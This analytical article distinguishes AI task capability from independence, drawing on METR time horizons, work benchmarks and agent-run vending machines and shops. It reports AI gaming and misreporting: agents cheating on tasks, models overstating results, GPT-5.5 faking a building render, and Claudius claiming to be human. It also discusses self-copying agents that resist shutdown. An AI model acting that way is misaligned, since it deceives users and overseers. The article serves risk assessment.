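# Task capability and independence in AI risk assessment

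## What is the difference between doing a task and being independent?

An AI system can be very good at a job and still rely on people for everything it needs to do it, including instructions, accounts, money for computers and the electricity to run them. Task capability is how well a system does a specified task when someone supplies everything the task needs. Independence is how well the system could manage if people stopped supplying those things. Researchers who assess the risks of advanced AI have to consider both. Much writing on AI uses "autonomous" for both, which makes it easy to draw conclusions about one from evidence about the other.

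*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a typical case from early 2026. A researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical pattern in the afterglow of the Big Bang. Specialists had spent months to years on comparable programs with fewer features. Claude worked for a few days, and its program's results came within one percent of those from the standard reference program. The program was not production quality, and Claude spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

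People provided nearly everything around that work. The researcher set the goal and an accuracy target of 0.1%, worked out a written plan with Claude, and pointed the agent to the reference program so it could test itself. The work ran on a shared computer cluster, and the sample script in the post requests one graphics processor for 48 hours. The researcher checked progress on a phone and could log in and redirect the work at any time. People also bought the cluster's chips, kept it running and paid for the computing.

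A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. An agent is a model placed in software that lets it take actions, see the results and continue. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent, and OpenAI and Anthropic stress different properties. An evaluation is a test that developers or outside groups run to find out what a system can do. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. It depends partly on what the system needs from people, because they can in principle stop supplying it, though the system may do a lot of damage before anyone does.

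### Six properties of one agent

| Term | Meaning | The agent that wrote the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Task capability | How well a system does a specified task when someone supplies everything the task needs | High, with gaps |
| Operational autonomy | How far a system chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human direction or approval | Considerable: days of work with occasional check-ins |
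| Economic self-sufficiency | Earning enough to buy everything the system needs, while people still produce those things | None |
| Physical self-sufficiency | Being able to keep running and growing with no human labour anywhere in the supply chain | None |
| Persistence | Continuing to run over time despite faults, costs and attempts to stop it | Slight: its notes let a new session resume, but a person had to start that session |
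| Expansion | Growing in number of copies, computing power or other resources | None beyond the machine that people allotted to it |

Task capability and operational autonomy do not always go together. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, had a swarm of AI agents run for a week without human intervention to build a web browser that, in his words, "kind of works". Anthropic relayed an account from the payments company Stripe that Claude Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Cursor's agents worked unsupervised for longer, but Stripe's change seems to have been better engineered. In both cases a company ran the project and paid for it.

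An agent becomes economically self-sufficient at break-even, when its expected revenue covers the full cost of running it. It could then pay its own server bills, but people would still staff the data centre and the power station. A physically self-sufficient agent would not need those people either, which is close to what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. Grand terms make this difference easy to miss. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses its title for a system that earns money, buys computing with it, copies itself across cloud services and adapts to countermeasures. Even at the top of the paper's scale, the agent still has to buy computing from someone.

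A system can persist or expand without being independent, because people can provide both. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that persistence can arise from ordinary design and organisational choices, and that an institution's dependence on a process can sustain it even when no single copy of the model runs continuously. A firm's payroll software, for example, persists because the firm depends on it. A company can also start ten thousand copies of an agent that has never earned any money. Evaluators use the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for a system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adjust to new conditions without human help. ARA therefore requires more than persistence or expansion, because the system has to bring them about itself.

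### The layers of external provisioning

External provisioning is what others supply to keep a system running. It has roughly seven layers, starting with the ones nearest to the agent's daily work.

1. Instructions. Someone states the goal, the limits and what counts as success. For the solver this meant the plan, the accuracy target and the reference program.
2. Model weights and software. The weights are the numbers that training fixes in the network, and an agent also needs the program that connects the model to its tools. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can interrupt the service. Anthropic once had to announce that access to Claude Fable 5 was unavailable, and later that it had restored it.
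3. Accounts, legal identity and permissions. The solver agent needed a place on the cluster and a code repository. Ordinary banking is harder still for an agent, because, as Qu and colleagues note, it has no identity as a natural person. They expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency wallets, which answer to whoever holds the key.
4. Money. Every step costs something. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, that model can run ambiguous engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, at a price of $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes.
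5. Computers and network. The agent has to run on some machine, and reach others.
6. Electricity and repair. Power has to arrive without a break, and technicians replace failed disks, fans and processors.
7. New chips and the industry behind them. Processors age and fail. Replacements come from factories that depend in turn on toolmakers, chemical plants, mines and the people who work in them.

People can cut off some of these supplies much faster than others. Qu and colleagues describe today's typical agent as tied to a sponsor who supplies accounts, computing and means of payment. Terminating such an agent is trivial, because the sponsor can shut down the process or revoke the credentials. If the chip factories closed tomorrow, existing data centres would go on working for years. But the supplies that people can cut off fastest are probably also the ones an agent could most easily replace,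 with a stolen password or another model whose weights anyone can download, whereas nobody could quickly replace a chip factory.

Money is special among the layers because it can buy others. An agent with funds can rent computers, and the rent pays for the electricity and, indirectly, for the next generation of chips. This works only while people are there to sell, so an economically self-sufficient agent still depends on people for layers five, six and seven.

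*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) is unusual in treating supply as part of autonomy. Xu argues that infrastructure built around people cannot support genuine agent autonomy, and proposes replacing it with a system that uses blockchains (shared ledgers with no central keeper). The system has five layers: hardware and energy, identity, reasoning and tools, payments, and collective governance. These include much of what is discussed above, but no layer is dedicated to manufacturing new hardware, so the proposal addresses economic self-sufficiency far more than physical self-sufficiency.

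It would be unfair to expect one AI agent to meet all its own physical needs, since no person does. A software engineer cannot make a laptop or run a power grid. But the engineer has a legal identity, savings, the ability to take another job, and a body that keeps living when a contract ends, all of which the solver agent lacked. Only humanity as a whole, or some large part of it, provides for itself in the strict physical sense, so the fair comparison at that level is between an economy and a whole population of AI systems and machines.

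### What scales of autonomy measure

Most scholarly scales of AI autonomy measure freedom from human direction. Lassiter and Bent's survey compares four of them, including one from the OECD. All four measure how much the human still does or decides, and none has a step for who pays or who owns the machine.

Two of these scales come up often. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the engineering scheme for self-driving cars and grades a system by how much oversight it receives from its principal, the person or group that directs it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades a system by the role that remains for the user. The two sets of levels do not match exactly, but on both scales a higher level means less human involvement.

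| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restricted: one automated task, with the rest under the principal's direct oversight | Operator: the user plans, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Partial: a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Intermediate: most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Consultant: the agent leads, and the user gives feedback |
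| 4 | High: all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Approver: the user resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Full: all tasks, without oversight or control | Observer: the user reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to contrast negative freedom, which is freedom from certain external constraints, with positive freedom, the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. A system that relies on someone else's servers and credit card has less positive freedom in this sense. However, they define autonomy for AI agents as the capacity to act "without external direction or control", and base their levels on that definition. This suits their purpose of working out where oversight is necessary, but a system could reach level 5, the highest, on a computer that its owner rents by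 the hour. At level 0, a system relies entirely on its principal for its ability to act, but the five higher levels depend only on how much supervision remains.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. To demonstrate the separation, they keep the model, tools, computer and request fixed and vary only the user's role. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the person does the research while the agent suggests search queries. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report. An agent with limited capability can also have high autonomy, such as one that can use only a calculator but works through thousands of sums in the background with nobody watching.

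If this is right, a benchmark score cannot measure an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose a test that starts with no human help and adds help in stages until the agent passes a set threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. They also warn against reading too much into the levels, since an agent that can earn revenue alone poses similar risks to one that can do so after a single click of approval.

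Capability and autonomy are probably not completely separate, and Feng and colleagues grant that capability can influence autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what the organisation permits. Capability sets the upper limit on permission, but the organisation can permit less, much as a competent employee may still need a signature. This seems more accurate than a complete separation, because a company can restrict a strong agent but cannot get long, difficult work out of a weak one by giving it more freedom. Even at the top capability level, where one example is "unmanned manufacturing", the test is whether the agent can run the operation, with no mention of who provides the plant.

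Sienicki and Sienicki call autonomy "an engineering and deployment property". They distinguish the model, which generates outputs, from the agent, which adds a way to select and execute actions, and from the deployed service, which adds infrastructure, permissions and organisational responsibility. Autonomy, memory and access to resources depend on that larger arrangement, so nobody can infer them from the model alone. The same Claude model that wrote a solver over several days can only answer one message at a time in a plain chat window. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel agree that one model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and affordances, the actions its surroundings make possible.

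Sienicki and Sienicki list access as a separate factor, by which they mean the channels through which a system affects the world. Access is easy to confuse with provisioning, which is what the system receives from the world. A bank login serves as both, but an electricity supply is only provisioning because it gives an agent no influence over anyone.

How an AI system gets the resources it needs to run is generally neglected, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) partly addresses it. The highest level of its scale is a system that can acquire resources, spawn sub-agents or modify its own deployment. Because any one of these abilities is enough, an agent that only starts sub-agents within its owner's budget qualifies, as does one that pays for its own operation.

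Roboticists had to think about supply earlier because robots run on batteries. The field's standard definition is still about guidance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a robot as autonomous if it can perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct external guidance. But *Dynamic Power Distribution and Energy Management in a Reconfigurable Multi-Robotic Organism* (2012) uses a separate term, "energy autonomy or self-sufficiency", for a robot's ability to regain energy from its environment. *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007), a review of how artificial life research uses the word, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who reserved the term for robots that carry their own energy and computing.

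"Autonomy: A Review and a Reappraisal" distinguishes behavioural autonomy, which is acting without ongoing human intervention, from constitutive autonomy, which belongs to systems that produce and maintain themselves as living cells do. It argues that behavioural autonomy is so easy to achieve that the word "autonomy" risks losing its meaning. Constitutive autonomy is close to physical self-sufficiency, and current robots are not autonomous by that standard.

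Evaluators have added a meaning of autonomy based on task length. Some researchers grade autonomy by whether tasks take people minutes, hours, days or months, according to the review in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR (2026) describes this as a method for measuring "autonomous capabilities". Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for leading models at a 50% success rate. Models have since improved so much that they nearly saturated even an expanded set of tasks, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report.

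A long task requires a model to maintain a plan, notice its own mistakes and recover from them without help. The 2025 paper attributes much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. A time horizon is still a measure of task capability, though. The evaluators write the task, provide the machine and pay for the run, and time horizons could grow from hours to months while people continued to provide all of these.

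## What does a human-level test result show?

In nearly every test on which AI systems now match people, including METR's, the evaluators supply whatever the system needs, whether the subject is software, law or design. A human-level result means that a system did as well as a person after the evaluators had arranged everything else, so its meaning depends a lot on what they arranged.

### How evaluators build a test

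In one 2026 study, researchers at Princeton and several other institutions gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' authors reviewed the agents' work. Each agent got six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, credits for graphics processors, a Linux virtual machine and open web access, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Most evaluators supply less, but they follow roughly the same five steps.

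1. They choose the task and decide what counts as success. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the answers. In the Princeton study, human scientists had already found questions worth months of work. An independent system would have to work out for itself what was worth doing.
2. They supply the files, tools and accounts. This includes the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. METR chooses a scaffold by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. This help can matter a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on a set of software problems by almost 40%.
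3. They set a budget and provide the computers. The agent spends money that it did not earn, on machines that other people power and repair.
4. They run the agent and stop it. METR makes six independent attempts at each task, about a thousand runs in all, and often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, so the agent never has to keep itself going.
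5. They grade the output. METR's reviewers also look for cheating and correct the scores where they find it. A bad grade costs the agent nothing, because the next attempt starts from the same files and the same budget.

Evaluators have good reasons to supply all this. The people METR hires for comparison generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, which keeps the comparison fair. If an agent had to rent its own server before starting, evaluators couldn't tell whether it failed because it programmed poorly or because its payment was declined. But making the test a fairer measure of task capability also makes it less informative about how the system would cope without the evaluators.

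### Time horizons

In the first version of METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*) proposed the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. In the 2025 study they earned extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if it ran past eight hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. METR then has the agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve is

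p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and T is the 50% horizon. When t equals T, p is exactly one half.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work unattended, but agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who knew which tasks the agent always gets right could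 give it only those, but an agent working alone would have to know for itself which tasks they were.

In the 2025 study, horizons doubled about every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes. AISI, which uses experts' estimates of how long tasks take, found that the best models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. AISI's experts had defined these "well-scoped" tasks in advance. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that were hard enough.

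METR's newest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human side of the comparison gets weaker as tasks get longer, though. In its January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

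In the same update, models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR similarly reported in its earlier *Progress Report* (2026) that agents were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks where progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker where the work needed strategic judgement or a good model of an adversary. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated.

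Records of real work inside AI companies provide a useful check on test results. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13% (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing software for inference, the computing that runs a finished model (25%). OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*). Work that appears finished can also contain mistakes that people have to correct.

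Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI performance on benchmarks is enormously different from performance on real work. At an 80% success rate, he puts the real-work horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was around four hours in early 2026. Naam's title is probably too strong. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might finish the same task up to ten times faster, so METR's hours are not directly comparable with the companies'. Naam grants this, but calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks still overstate the companies' figures by a factor of 33 to 41. Even if half of that were an artefact, a week-long horizon would not show that a model can reliably do a week of ordinary work.

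### Tests made from paid work

Other evaluators base their tests on paid work. For GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks from 44 occupations. Experts then compared model and human output without knowing which was which, and rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals in most sectors. That result is also out of date. OpenAI has since built a second version with longer projects from consulting, finance and design, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. A gain over an earlier model does not show how often experts would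 prefer the new model's work to a professional's.

The original GDPval put every detail the model needed into the prompt. The research firm SemiAnalysis criticized this because gathering context is a large part of most jobs, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. SemiAnalysis's own test, GDPx, released on November 2, 2026, puts models in simulated workplaces for up to eight hours. In one finance task, they have to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files. In the first results, the best model passed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

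The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields including architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about double the next model's rate (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). Evaluators had graded only 218 of its projects, but its rate would still be 14.6% if it had failed all the others. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best current rate is probably higher than 16.1%.

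The two tests gave very different results in the autumn of 2025, near parity on one and 2.5% on the other. How much the evaluators supplied may not fully explain the gap, because the projects in the Remote Labor Index also require professional design software, which agents are bad at using. Human graders are still necessary. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose actual 3D model was flawed, and a grader had to open the model to notice. When the team tried AI judges instead, the judges put GPT-5.5's score almost three times too high.

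Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out much of a freelancer's work. The person who first did each project also had to find the client, agree on a price, get paid and cover the rent between jobs. Business experiments are needed to test whether an agent can do all that at a profit.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that OpenAI was wrong to choose GDPval's fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact will be concentrated in a few of them. They instead picked fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. Both approaches select tasks by their value to a customer, not by whether an agent would need them to keep itself running.

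### Epoch's two studies

In an October round of tests, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) describes 65% as a failure, because an editor would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. The paper adds that the models may have earned their points on the easier parts of each task.

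One of the failures is especially relevant to independence. While running a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It did not notice the mistake and presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In this case, a human reviewer could correct the error.

In November, Hong (2026) again tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own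 output to better work by people.

The result "none on any task" is less absolute than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the staff had partly automated that step. If a test drops each task as soon as models master it, the remaining tasks will always be ones they can't yet do. The finding is still informative because it covers ordinary duties at a small research organisation.

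Epoch's other study, "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about AI's ability to invent one.

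The Princeton study supports the same conclusion. Reviewers rejected both agent papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data and never returned to them. They also stopped with less than half of their $3,000 spent, though they could see their usage and had instructions to use the money. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline. The study covered only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Even so, agents that cannot sensibly spend a $3,000 budget seem far from able to manage an income.

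### From "does the tasks" to "could manage alone"

Discussions of AI risk sometimes infer from strong test results that a system could manage alone. This inference needs several premises that people rarely state. Here "manage alone" means economic self-sufficiency, which is easier to reach than physical self-sufficiency.

| Premise | Do the task tests support it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The system does the test tasks as well as a person. | Largely, for well-specified work on a computer. Much less for work that needs judgement. |
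| 2. It does equally well outside the test, where the context is incomplete and success is hard to check. | Only in part. Success rates at OpenAI are rising, but people still correct the results. |
| 3. The test tasks cover everything that managing alone requires, such as finding customers, holding accounts and renting computers. | No. Business experiments and RepliBench, a set of tests of self-copying skills, cover some of it. |
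| 4. It can decide which of these things to do, and when, without a person setting the goal. | Hardly. The evaluators set the goal. |
| 5. It can keep this up for months or years, and recover when something goes wrong. | No. Runs last hours or days, and the evaluators make repairs. |
| 6. Its surroundings allow it: others will sell to it, and nobody stops it. | Untested. The evaluators want the agent to run. |
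| Conclusion: the system could manage alone. | It follows only if all six premises hold. |

Lassiter and Bent also say that an established collection of agent benchmarks measures specific capabilities, such as competitive programming, and leaves out the components of agency. Definitions of general intelligence can leave them out too. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, counts an AI as generally intelligent if it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and acknowledges that this definition excludes most actual jobs.

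Skill at a hard task is good evidence of skill at much easier ones, so a test of skill doesn't need to cover everything. A system that can write a cosmology program should be able to rent a server, and today's best models can probably do most of the individual chores of staying online. But a system able to rent a server could still have no money or legal identity, or forget to renew the contract.

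Test results are better evidence against independence than for it. A model that fails most hour-long software tasks is very unlikely to keep itself running against opposition. METR used time horizons this way in November 2025, when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step up from earlier models. The risks it considered included rogue replication, in which an AI copies itself outside human control. The model's 50% horizon was about 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Horizons are now around a working week, so this argument is much less reassuring. But a long horizon doesn't show that a model could operate independently, because it removes only one obstacle and others remain.

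A similar confusion affects predictions about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Even if that happened, the AI could still be totally dependent on people. A firm could replace its whole accounts department with agents that would stop running the day the firm stopped paying for them.

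### The arithmetic of repeated success

Staying in operation for a long time is different from doing one hard task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't build on one another. Much of the work of staying in operation seems to consist of small, separate tasks like these, such as paying a bill, renewing an account or noticing that a disk is full. A longer time horizon might help little with them, but small differences in reliability add up to a lot over time.

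If a system has the same probability p of getting through each week, and the weeks are independent, its chance of lasting n weeks is pⁿ. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.999, a difference of less than two percentage points, therefore raises its chance of lasting a year (52 weeks) from about 35% to about 95%.

Task tests provide very little information about reliability in this range. METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success. If a model had an 80% chance of getting through each week, its chance of lasting a year would be about one in 110,000, although staying online for a week may well be easier than METR's tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Some evaluators ask the same question several times. On a test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered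 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would imply about 91% on a single attempt. But the questions probably vary a lot in difficulty, so the model may get some right almost every time and others wrong almost every time.

The obvious reply is that most failures don't end anything. People miss payments and break laptops all the time, and then they sort it out. What matters for survival is the rate of failures that the system cannot repair. Call the weekly chance of a failure f and the share of failures that the system repairs r. The chance of lasting a year is then

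(1 − f(1 − r))^52

A system that fails in 2% of weeks but repairs 19 of every 20 failures has a 0.1% chance of ruin each week, which brings its chance of avoiding ruin for the year back up to about 95%. A system that fails in one week out of five would do just as well if it repaired 199 of every 200 failures.

This reply is correct, so a system with a mediocre success rate won't necessarily have a short life. But r has to be the share of failures that the system repairs by itself. When METR's staff restart a broken run, or a researcher at OpenAI fixes an agent's code, the repair rate measures the agent and the people together. A system also has to notice a failure before it can repair it, and the experiment in which GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery suggests that this is a weakness. However, METR attributed much of the early growth in time horizons to better recovery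 from mistakes, so r is probably rising with task capability.

Assuming that weeks are independent can make survival estimates too low or too high. If some systems are much sturdier than others, more of them will last the year than the average weekly rate suggests. Suppose half of a group has a weekly survival probability of 0.999 and the other half has 0.961. The average is 0.98, but about 54% of the group would survive the year because few of the sturdier systems would fail. The estimate can be too high when a system relies on spare copies that share a weakness. Ten copies protect against a failed disk, but if one account pays for all ten, freezing that account stops them all.

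## Can an AI agent earn enough to pay for itself?

An agent that recovered from every fault would still stop when its money ran out. Since 2025, several companies have given agents real money to test whether they can earn more than they spend. Nearly all the agents lost money. The few results that look better come from the companies behind the agents, and none of those results shows an agent's income covering the full cost of running it.

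### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- Operational independence: it does its tasks without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough to keep itself running, with no fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
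- Adaptive capability: it changes its strategies, tools or behaviour when conditions change.

Operational independence is close to operational autonomy, and resource autonomy is close to economic self-sufficiency. Qu and colleagues expect agents to gain these properties in stages, and they describe four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Long tasks, using a sponsor's accounts, computers and means of payment | The sponsor |
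| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own money, and expect at least to break even | Whoever runs the machine or account it depends on, however much money it has |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new copies faster than others can shut them down | New platform rules or markets that end its income |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | A lack of anyone willing to sell it computing |

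Level 2 begins at break-even, which Qu and colleagues write as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs over the same period are inference (running the model), outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees on cryptocurrency payments, and money wasted on failures and retries. This list leaves out advertising, stock, rent and wages. An agent that sells only its own digital work might avoid most of those, but they were among the main costs in the real businesses that agents have run so far.

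An invented example shows how the condition works. Suppose an agent costs $35 a day to run and earns $100 for each job it completes. Let d be the share of days on which it has a customer and s the share of jobs it gets right. It breaks even when

100 × d × s ≥ 35

If the agent attempts one job every day, d is 1 and it needs a success rate of 35% to break even. If a customer turns up only one day in five, an agent that succeeds half the time earns an average of $10 a day, which is $25 less than its costs. An agent that never failed would earn $20 a day and still lose $15. Finding demand can therefore matter more than skill, but the usual tests of task capability measure only s, because the evaluators set d to 1.

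Breaking even on average is also not enough to stay in business. The agent that has a customer every day and succeeds half the time makes an average profit of $15 a day. If it starts with $105, pays its $35 each morning and closes on the first morning it can't, it still has about a 31% chance of closing at some point. Starting with $350 cuts the chance to under 2%. Qu and colleagues therefore expect a self-funding agent to hold reserves.

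An agent might also earn a surplus without being able to keep it. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. Each copy could have its own wallet. All the copies could share one wallet with the developer, who could restrain them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy could pay the developer a kind of tax once its balance passed a threshold. Qu and colleagues think the arrangements that pay the developer are more likely to come early, so the developer would probably still have a financial interest in the first self-funding agents.

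### Vending machines

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents by having them run real businesses, put a Claude agent called Claudius in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic described Project Vend as a preliminary test of AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources. At first Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

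For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a way to take payment before ordering goods, a tool for setting reminders, and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The manager could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. An agent could still be easy to exploit. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), in late 2025 Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a vending agent that Andon Labs had helped set up into giving away its entire stock, and the agent went bankrupt.

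In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic had been doing so well after six months that it was getting boring, and that he didn't think people could do much better. This is the most favourable verdict on any of these businesses, but it is a founder's opinion of his own project, with no accounts to support it. An office vending machine also has an unusually easy market because its customers already work in the building, so in the invented example's terms, d is high before the agent does anything.

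### The shop and the café

Andon Labs moved on to a much harder business in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a shop in an expensive part of San Francisco. It gave a Claude agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed job applicants and managed two people. It expected to make a profit within three months. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders thought this unlikely but hoped that newer models could make the shop profitable before its three-year lease ended.

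The shop lost about $13,000 in its early days, and Luna calculated that it needed to take in around $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. After about five months, revenue was around $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). That is roughly $130 a day, about a quarter of what Luna had said it needed. A little over $60,000 of the budget remained. Andon Labs owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the AI, about as much as the shop's entire revenue.

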